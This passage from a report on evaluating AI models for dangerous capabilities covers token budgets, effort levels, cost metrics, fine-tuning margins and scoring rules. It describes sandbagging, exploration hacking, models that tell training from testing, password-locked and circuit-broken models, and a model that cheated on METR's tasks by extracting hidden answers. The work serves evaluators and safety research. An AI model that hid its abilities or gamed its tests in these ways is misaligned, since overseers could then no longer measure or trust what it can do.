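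Progress still looked fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that these two models succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of the longest tasks despite the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon reliably.

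The limit of 2.5 million tokens is reasonable for comparing models, since a test that every model passes cannot separate them. But to rule out a capability, the evaluator would need a budget at least as large as the attacker's. The limit matters less for showing that a model has a capability, because a model that succeeds with 2.5 million tokens can also succeed with more.

Some reported gains from larger token budgets include gains from a second attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, in which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens per task. According to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon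 from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of those reruns would probably have succeeded with the original budget, just as two runs at the same effort level solve more tasks than one. To isolate the effect of the budget, an evaluator could rerun the failures at both 2 million and 10 million tokens and compare the results.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns from additional tokens, with performance levelling off past a certain number for models from every release period examined. An evaluator can look for this plateau by raising the budget on a sample of tasks until the success rate stops rising. The evaluator has to repeat this for each new model, and perhaps for each new scaffold, since an agent that has run out of room for its notes may stall where a better-organised one would continue.

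When larger budgets are too expensive, the evaluator can treat runs that hit the limit the same way as refusals. In the laboratory's test, the helpful-only version solved 55 tasks at medium effort. Suppose 12 of the 45 failed runs hit the token limit and the other 33 ended because the model gave up or submitted a wrong answer. With an unlimited budget, the same runs would have solved between 55 and 67 tasks. That rules out reaching a threshold of 75 at that setting, but not a threshold of 60.

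Effort and budget also interact. Suppose a break-in takes the model 1.5 million tokens at medium effort and 3 million at high effort. Under a limit of 2.5 million, the model succeeds at medium effort and fails at high effort, even if high effort would be more reliable without the limit. Sun and colleagues kept such limits fixed as they raised the effort. On SWE-Bench Pro they followed the benchmark's rule that a solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure, and Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task. Some of the reversals may come from these limits. An evaluator who raises the effort should also raise the budget, because otherwise the model may have less chance to finish at the higher effort setting.

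### Cost and speed

Cost metrics often have their worst case at lower effort because the success rate cannot rise above 100%, however much is spent. An effort level that costs twice as much must solve twice as many tasks to yield the same number of solutions per dollar, which is impossible if the model already solves more than half of them at the lower level.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that raising reasoning effort from 25 to 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens but raised the Terminal-Bench score by only a tenth. The last part of the increase was the least efficient, since effort levels from 60 to 80 gave most of the accuracy of the maximum for less than half the tokens.

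The DeepSWE retries allow a direct comparison of the two metrics. The last column below shows the success rate divided by the mean cost per task.

| Model and retry policy | Tasks solved | Mean cost per task | Solved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low twice | 59.6% | $1.69 | **35** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh twice | **79.9%** | $6.04 | 13 |
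| GPT-5.6 Luna, low twice | 2.8% | $0.03 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low then xhigh | 57.1% | $0.31 | **185** |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh twice | **70.6%** | $0.43 | 166 |

If attacks behaved like these software tasks, a spy agency with one target would use GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh, while a gang with thousands of targets would get almost three times as many successes for its money at low effort. Luna, by contrast, solves so few tasks at low effort that the more expensive level yields more successes for the money. The lowest effort is therefore not always the worst case for cost, and an evaluator can't assume that the worst-case effort level for one model applies to another.

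Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on low. GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on Terminal-Bench tasks that it solved at every effort level. Each call sends the growing record of the run back to the model, so the runs with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much.

A metric such as "tasks solved for under $5" depends on the price limit the evaluator sets. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. A $1 limit would exclude many of the xhigh solutions, while a $5 limit would exclude few. As the limit rises, the worst case moves towards the effort level that solves the most tasks.

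The token budget can create the same conflict. Suppose the laboratory's 55 solutions at medium effort came from runs with a spending limit of $20 per task. The 34 solutions that cost under $5 averaged $3, the other 21 averaged $8, and all 45 failures used the full $20. The total is $1,170, or about $21 per solution. With a limit of $5, the laboratory would solve only those 34 tasks, but it would spend $432, or about $13 per solution. The $20 limit is therefore the worst case for the number of tasks solved, while the $5 limit is the worst case for the cost per solution. Both limits give the same count of tasks solved for under $5, so the evaluator can get that count from the $20 runs without repeating the test.

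Speed can also conflict with success rate. If defenders notice an intrusion and respond within half an hour, a model that breaks in after 20 minutes at medium effort may be more dangerous than one that succeeds more often but takes 50 minutes at high effort. An attacker can also finish sooner by running several agents at once. In preliminary tests with ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild existing programs, DeepSeek's best team of agents reached the required standard within eight hours in 30.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.4 per cent for its best single agent. Extra agents use more computation, so the fastest setting may use neither the least computation nor the highest effort.

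Switching between reasoning levels can raise a model's success rate while reducing cost. Sun and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model started at its lowest level and retried at its highest only after an outside check showed that it had failed. On Terminal-Bench, this would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent compared with always using xhigh, and reduce the cost by 17.4 per cent. Many users have no reliable way to check for failure, but someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether the attempt worked. An evaluator who tests only fixed effort levels would then underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds and overestimate the cost.

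## Fine-tuning and the margin for elicitation not tried

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, which scaffolds, reasoning effort and token budgets leave unchanged. It usually takes far less data and computation than the original training. It can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and some attackers will be able to do it too. No evaluator can try every elicitation method, so a rule-out claim usually also needs a safety margin for improvements that others might find later.

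### What fine-tuning corrects and what it teaches

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators show the model tasks with good answers, called demonstrations, and training makes similar answers more likely. This requires somebody who can do the task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well, so evaluators only need a way to recognise success, but the model has to succeed occasionally for training to work.

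For the laboratory's break-in test, the demonstrations would be records of successful break-ins on practice machines. Reinforcement learning may be easier to set up, since a program can check whether the model reported the right string. Either method could correct refusals, clumsy tool use, giving up early, or sandbagging.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. Suppose the helpful-only version solves 55 tasks before fine-tuning and 63 afterwards. The model might already have had the skill to solve the extra eight, or it might have learned it during fine-tuning. If the attacker can fine-tune the model too, it doesn't matter where the skill came from, and the laboratory should use 63. If customers can only send prompts, 63 is still safe for a rule-out claim but could be too high for a rule-in claim.

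Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a test of translating single words. The number of demonstrations roughly indicates whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, because a handful of examples can't teach a model to program but might be enough to bring out a hidden ability to program.

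### When training removes underperformance

In the Redwood Research essay, Clymer sets out an argument for why fine-tuning should remove sandbagging. The evaluator divides a collection of dangerous tasks into a training set and a test set. The argument has two premises:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance, so that the model scores worse by holding back than by trying.

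If both are true, training should push the model towards full effort, and the change should carry over to the test.

The premise about training tasks can fail when there are few of them. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. A model might sandbag on only one, such as secretly colluding with another AI system. Half the time, that task will end up in the test set, so the model will never be trained on the task where it sandbags.

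Fine-tuning can also fail because the model can tell training from testing. During supervised fine-tuning, the model continues text that someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own. A model that recognises its own writing could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still sandbag in the test. Evaluators could make this harder by mixing human and model text at irregular intervals within each demonstration. They could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

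The premise about the training signal fails if the model is better than the people training it. Human demonstrations then teach it to work at a human level, and human graders may not notice that it is holding back. People can compensate for a while by taking longer, for example a week on an answer that the model produces in five minutes. But the model's best strategy may be one that people wouldn't think of. Clymer notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse.

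Even when both premises hold, some sandbagging may survive training. Underperforming on one task in a thousand barely affects the average training score, so training may not correct it, and that one task could be the dangerous one. In reinforcement learning, a model could also engage in exploration hacking, which means never trying its best strategies so that training never reinforces them. Clymer thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

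Clymer suggests that an evaluator who can't rely on fine-tuning check whether the model can work out a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. He doubted that the models of the time could sandbag selectively, but that is a weak basis for trusting later models, especially as other researchers have since seen models underperform in controlled tests without being explicitly told to.

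### Models that hide an ability behind a password

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions.

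Where the answers were long, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. The results also bear on Clymer's premises:

- Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked the others, even when each kind had its own password. Training on kinds of problem that the researchers had left out when they taught the model to hide its ability was not very effective, even though the model had begun to underperform on those too.
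- Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, produced scores above that model's own but often far below the hidden ability, however many the researchers used.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password is a simple switch and that real sandbagging might work differently. In a small experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide the ability later.

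*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a kind of model whose hidden capabilities are harder to elicit, using a training method called circuit-breaking. Prompting recovered the hidden answers to multiple-choice questions from both kinds of model, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. The study concludes that evaluators should fine-tune where they can.

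A later study complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral models. Unlike the "base" versions, the "instruct" versions had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows percentage accuracy after elicitation.

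| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | **57.8** | **51.4** | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | **60.8** | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | **34.0** |
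| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

No method was best for all four models. Fine-tuning all the weights recovered only about half of what prompting did from the password-locked base model, and solved examples recovered less than half of what the circuit-broken base model could do. The fine-tuning results may be poor partly because some of the study's comparisons used as few as four or sixteen demonstrations.

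Niyigaba and colleagues also proposed a new method. They first compared the activity of a model's attention heads, which move information between words, when they told the model to answer honestly and when they gave it a reason to fail. Heads that normally work in groups became less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the lost accuracy, and more than switching off random heads did on average. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

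When the researchers trained small adjustments to those heads, the method came within six points of the best entry in every column of the table, and beat it by about five points on the circuit-broken instruct model. The method requires an evaluator who can produce both honest and sandbagging behaviour for comparison. A model that sandbags without being asked may differ internally from one that sandbags on request.

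Fine-tuning results also varied between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to sandbag on a general knowledge test, full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 27 per cent to an average of 64 per cent over five trials, with a reported spread of 19 points either way. A claim that rules out a capability should therefore rest on several fine-tuning runs, and the best run should be confirmed on fresh questions.

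### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone could fine-tune them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computation but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

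They removed refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, then used separate recipes for biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Main training material | Biology questions, laboratory protocols with planted errors, web research tasks | 264 hacking challenges |
| Tools | Web browser | Command line and web browser |
| Refusals before training | Frequent on one test, rare on the others | None |
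| Result of training | Large gains on several tests | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped much in cybersecurity. The model had never refused the hacking tests. Even after training with a browser, it didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so a small amount of extra training on hacking challenges made little difference.

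The biology and cyber results came from different fine-tuned models, so the study's worst case is an envelope across separate models. The study does not show whether a single model trained on both kinds of material could have matched each specialist. The envelope also excludes self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. Wallace and colleagues didn't train for it because they thought the model was far from the danger threshold and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

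They also tried other methods for cybersecurity, including demonstrations from a stronger model and choosing the best of several actions at each step, but none added more than four percentage points. Unlimited retries would help more, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public software for flaws on a private machine, but would probably expose someone attacking a live network.

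OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded the model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's maximum capability. Their scaffolds were simple, and the cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might get further, so the scores still need a margin.

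### Where a safety margin comes from

METR's 2024 guidelines require evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better on the test tasks. Evaluators must also declare that any safety margin is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and somebody later compares the projection with what agents achieve.

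METR (2024), published alongside the guidelines, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, system administration and question answering. The original model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5 per cent of the time with a simple scaffold. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30 per cent. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the rate to 38 per cent, though this last increase was not statistically significant.

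The results suggest that an evaluator needs a much larger margin when starting with an untrained model than with a well-trained one. But METR did not treat eight points as a ceiling, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, left many obvious techniques untried, and expected substantial room for improvement. Its estimates might also be too high, because it chose tasks likely to show differences between these particular agents.

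A margin can also be expressed in training compute. The AI Security Institute states that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute. It does not name the research behind this statement, but the figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023). That paper reviewed published results for techniques such as tool use, prompting and fine-tuning, and ran no experiments of its own.

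Davidson and colleagues calculated a compute-equivalent gain for each technique, which is the training compute needed to reach a given score without the technique divided by the training compute needed with it. Most techniques had a gain of more than five, and some of more than twenty, so a margin of twenty would not have covered everything in the survey. For example, training on cleaned data and taking a majority vote among several answers gave a gain of more than 6 on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks.

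A newer estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which examined the gain from training models to reason at length before answering. Its central estimate was about 10, within a range from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning budget, the gain was four times as large on a mathematics test as on a science test. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

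These figures measure something different from those in the 2023 survey. They combine the effect of the training with that of the extra computation reasoning models use when answering, and Epoch calls them highly uncertain. Current models already have this training, so their scores include the gain. The figures are more useful as a sign of how large the gain from a single new technique can be than as a margin to add to today's scores.

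### Converting one margin into several

Suppose an evaluator settles on a margin equivalent to m times the training compute. If a metric rises by g points whenever training compute doubles, the evaluator should add

g × log₂(m)

points to its score. Five times the compute is 2.3 doublings, and twenty times is 4.3.

| Margin | Points added if g = 4 | Points added if g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the compute | 9 | 28 |
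| 20 times the compute | 17 | 52 |

Say the laboratory's model correctly answers 60 of 100 quiz questions about network security and solves 55 of the 100 break-in tasks, and the danger threshold for each is 75. The laboratory estimates from earlier models that the quiz score gains 4 points per doubling of compute and the break-in score gains 12. (These slopes are invented.) With a margin of five times the compute, the quiz score becomes 69 and the break-in score becomes 83, so the laboratory can make its rule-out claim for the quiz but not for the break-ins.

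If it had instead added ten points to each score, the results would have been 70 and 65, and it would have ruled out both. Ten points is slightly more than the compute margin requires for the quiz, but 18 points too few for the break-ins. Adding 28 points to both would cover the break-ins, but for the quiz would be equivalent to 125 times the compute. A flat margin in points is therefore more cautious for the quiz than for the break-ins.

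Using the same compute multiple for both is better, but it assumes that future techniques will help both equally, and the Davidson and Epoch estimates give little reason to expect that. If the next technique helps as much as five times the compute on the quiz and twenty times on the break-ins, the laboratory should add 9 points to the quiz score and 52 to the break-in score. The break-in score would then be 107 out of 100, so the straight-line rule no longer works. An S-shaped curve that levels off near 100, like the ones Epoch fits, would be more realistic.

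Cost metrics need their own treatment because some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed add nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiply it by 100 or more. Majority voting on the science benchmarks multiplied it by more than 16, which would raise the cost of a $3 break-in to at least $48. Such a technique might increase the number of tasks solved without increasing the number solved for under five dollars. The margin for that second number should come from techniques that keep running costs low, such as fine-tuning.

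For the grader that flags attempted break-ins, the cautious direction is down. The laboratory should not credit it with improvements that nobody has made.

None of these margins is designed to cover sandbagging. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Mistral-24B to fail a general knowledge test, it scored 24 per cent, and their best method raised that to 71. An evaluator who saw only the first score and added a 28-point margin would have estimated 52 per cent, which is 19 points too low. A margin based on models that weren't sandbagging covers only the gain from improving already good elicitation, so the evaluator still has to deal with sandbagging separately.

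### Whether undiscovered gains are predictable

Any margin is a forecast about techniques that don't exist yet or that the evaluator doesn't know about. People who work on AI disagree about how accurate such forecasts can be.

The forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that models have large untapped abilities, which people consistently underestimate. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Companies now move on to the next model before they have fully explored the current one. On this view, failing to think of a better technique today is poor evidence that none exists, because researchers will know much more in three years. A model could already be well past a danger threshold when a test first shows it reaching that threshold.

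One commenter replied that the gap has probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of a model's ability on the kinds of task it covers. Models may still have untapped ability on messier tasks, but an evaluator can roughly bound it by assuming that a model could do as well on those as on the tasks it was trained for. The commenter guessed that using far more computation per answer might be like having a model from 6 to 12 months in the future, though at a much higher cost.

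Another commenter objected that a rough bound is not good enough when the stakes are high. Current elicitation methods may work less well as models become more capable, and the shortfall might look like an ordinary failure.

Small refinements of known methods may be fairly predictable even if new methods are not. In March 2024, METR found it hard to improve a well-trained GPT-4 by much, and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. But about six months after METR's result, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Epoch's estimate suggests that the new training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on some tests. A margin based on METR's eight points could easily have been too small for those tests.

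More data would help evaluators set this margin. Eli and Joel proposed projecting future improvements in compute-equivalent terms in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, though they described much of their early work as guesswork. METR's retrospective checks would show how often past margins had been large enough. If they nearly always were, evaluators could defend a probabilistic claim about a margin, for instance that an attacker with a million dollars has less than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it within a year. The claim would hold only for that year, which is manageable for a model on the developer's servers but not for one whose weights are public.

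## Choosing the scoring rule

Changing only the scoring rule can change which setting is the worst case, even though the runs themselves stay the same.

### One attempt, any of k and all of k

Suppose a model's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Evaluators commonly score repeated attempts in one of three ways.

| Rule | Usual name | Score for one task |
|---|---|---|
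| Average success | pass@1 | p |
| Success in at least one of k attempts | pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| Success in all k attempts | pass^k | p^k |

A benchmark's score is the mean of its task scores. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues used the any-of-k rule to measure how often Codex, an early programming model, could find a working solution in up to 100 tries. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the all-of-k rule for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed consistently.

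A model might solve every task half the time under setting A, but under setting B always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half.

| Setting | Average | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | **99.9%** | 0.1% |
| B | 50% | 50% | **50%** |

Settings A and B have the same average. Setting A is the worst case under the any-of-ten rule and setting B is the worst case under the all-of-ten rule, so an evaluator who uses both rules cannot treat either setting as a bound.

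For a given average m, the any-of-k score is highest when every task is equally hard for the model, and lowest when the model always or never solves each task. The all-of-k score is lowest in the first case and highest in the second. If only m is known, the any-of-k score could therefore be anywhere from m to 1 − (1 − m)^k, and the all-of-k score anywhere from m^k to m. If the laboratory's helpful-only model has a true average of 55 per cent at medium effort, its any-of-ten score could be anything from 55 to nearly 100 per cent, and its all-of-ten score anything from 0.3 to 55 per cent.

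To narrow these ranges, the evaluator has to run each task several times. With n runs of a task and c successes, the unbiased estimates for k up to n are

any-of-k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. It is tempting to put c/n in place of p in the simpler formulas, but on average this understates any-of-k and overstates all-of-k. With 4 successes in 20 runs, for example, the unbiased any-of-ten estimate is 95.7 per cent and the shortcut gives 89.3. For a rule-out claim about an attacker who can retry, the shortcut errs in the dangerous direction.

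### Attackers who can retry and operations that can't fail

The any-of-k rule suits an attacker who can fail without consequences, such as someone searching for software flaws on their own computer. The all-of-k rule suits an operation that ends at the first mistake. For example, an intruder might have to get past the same security check on ten identical machines, where one failure would alert the defenders.

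Both rules describe repeated attempts at the same task. But if the ten machines are all different, and each is like a task drawn at random from a very large test, settings A and B are equally dangerous. In both settings, the model breaks into at least one machine 99.9 per cent of the time and into all ten 0.1 per cent of the time. The average is therefore enough for a gang that tries each of many varied targets once.

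Many attackers fall somewhere in between, because each failure carries some risk of discovery. Suppose a failed attempt raises the alarm with probability a, and the attacker keeps trying until the model succeeds or the alarm goes off. The chance of success is then

p / (p + a(1 − p)).

If every failure raises the alarm, the chance of success is p, the single-attempt score. If one failure in ten does, that chance averages 91 per cent under setting A but stays at 50 per cent under setting B.

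All of this assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimates are valid only when each attempt leaves the outside world unchanged for the next. An evaluator can reset a practice machine between runs, but a real target may lock an account after three failures, which makes the any-of-k score too high. The attacker may also learn from a failure, which makes the score too low.

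The attacker also has to recognise the attempt that worked. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7 per cent of programming problems with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent with 100 attempts and a test to pick out a correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the answer the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5 per cent. A network intruder can see whether an attempt worked, but someone with a hundred versions of a laboratory protocol may have to carry them out to find the good one.

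### Two models with nearly the same average

Real results can come close to settings A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Each model tried each task 20 times, and a run counted as a success only if it passed every check, including that the company's records ended up in the right state.

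| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | **476** | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Claude Opus 5 | **66.5%** | 401 | **241** |

The average scores of Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra differ by less than one point, but Kimi K3 solved 116 more tasks than Astra at least once, and Astra solved 163 more tasks than Kimi K3 on every attempt. Astra resembles setting B because, on three quarters of the tasks, it succeeded on either every attempt or none. Kimi K3 was this consistent on only a fifth of the tasks.

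The estimation method also affects the all-of-20 score. Kimi K3's 68 tasks are 13.4 per cent of the total, but Li and colleagues report a score of 17.6 per cent because they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives some credit for tasks that the model solved in most of its runs.

This compares different models, so it doesn't show that changing one model's settings could make as large a difference. Evidence on that comes mainly from work on sampling temperature and reinforcement learning.

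### Sampling temperature

A language model picks each token at random from a weighted list. The temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts look alike. Raising the temperature makes the attempts vary more.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for a small model, with 679 million parameters, was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. A single attempt should be the model's best guess, but 100 attempts should vary, because only one has to work.

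Other researchers then varied the temperature with the number of attempts, k. *MultiPL-E* (2022) used a temperature of 0.2 for single attempts and 0.8 for 10 or 100. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tried five temperatures and reported the best result for each k, which is an envelope over temperatures. An attacker who controls the temperature and knows roughly how many attempts they can make could reach the matching point on that envelope.

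The 2021 figures come from a model that wrote short functions, so they are weak evidence about the best temperature for a current agent. Evaluators may also be unable to choose the temperature. Li and colleagues could not set it for OpenAI's o3-pro because the service doesn't accept a temperature, and an attacker using the same service would have the same restriction.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

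Reinforcement learning may also improve a model's score with one attempt more than its score with many. The evidence comes mostly from training in which a program checks the model's answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. During one training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Raising a trained model's temperature to restore some variety to its answers helped slightly, but the original still did better with many attempts.

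Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but didn't teach them new ones. If so, an evaluator who tests only the trained version could understate what an attacker could do with the original model and many attempts.

The conclusion started a dispute. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, says that one group of replies, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), attributes the conclusion to the choice of metric or too little training. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters clearly outperformed the models they were trained from at up to 16 attempts, but 16 attempts may be too few for the original models to catch up.

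Yang also checked whether the reversals were real. Across nine public models at the usual token limits, only one narrowly showed both a reliable lead with few attempts and a reliable loss with many, and that result was no longer reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The token limit alone could change the result. DeepScaleR-1.5B showed no reversal with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a reliable one with 32,000. The original model ran out of tokens more often, so a tight limit understated what it could do with many attempts.

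On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 8 and 11 points when scored on single attempts, but lost about 2 points when scored on whether any of 128 attempts succeeded. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

The losses came from the same kind of spread that separates setting B from setting A. For example, the original model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the original could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

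Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a trade-off between two stages of a single training run. From the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth, average success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while any-of-256 success fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it eventually lost more problems than it gained. A practitioner's report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, which gained 2.1 points on single attempts but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent on any-of-64.

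Agents may behave differently. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed a second search that depended on what the first had found. On these, the trained and original models were about equal with one attempt, but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not, while the reverse happened once. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

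Reinforcement learning can therefore lower an any-of-k score, but the losses are mostly a few points and usually appear only after dozens of attempts. The models in these studies are small, and most of the tests are in mathematics. If an attacker has only a handful of attempts, the trained model is the better one to test. If the attacker could make hundreds of attempts and also obtain the model from before reinforcement learning, the evaluator should test both.

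### When the model cheats

The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. This choice made a large difference when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same scaffold.

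| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

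The choice resembles the one for refusals. Dropping the runs means assuming the model would have done as well in them as in its honest ones. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs as successes credits the model with the whole length of each task. If a person would need 20 hours to write a program and the model copies the answer from a hidden file, the run counts as a 20-hour success. A real project seldom comes with a hidden answer, so the 270-hour figure is weak evidence of how long a project the model could complete. The figure is also well above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

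Counting cheating as success is cautious for a rule-out claim about honest work, because the model might have solved those tasks without cheating. Counting it as failure is cautious for a rule-in claim, as long as the evaluator has found all the cheating. Undetected cheating would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

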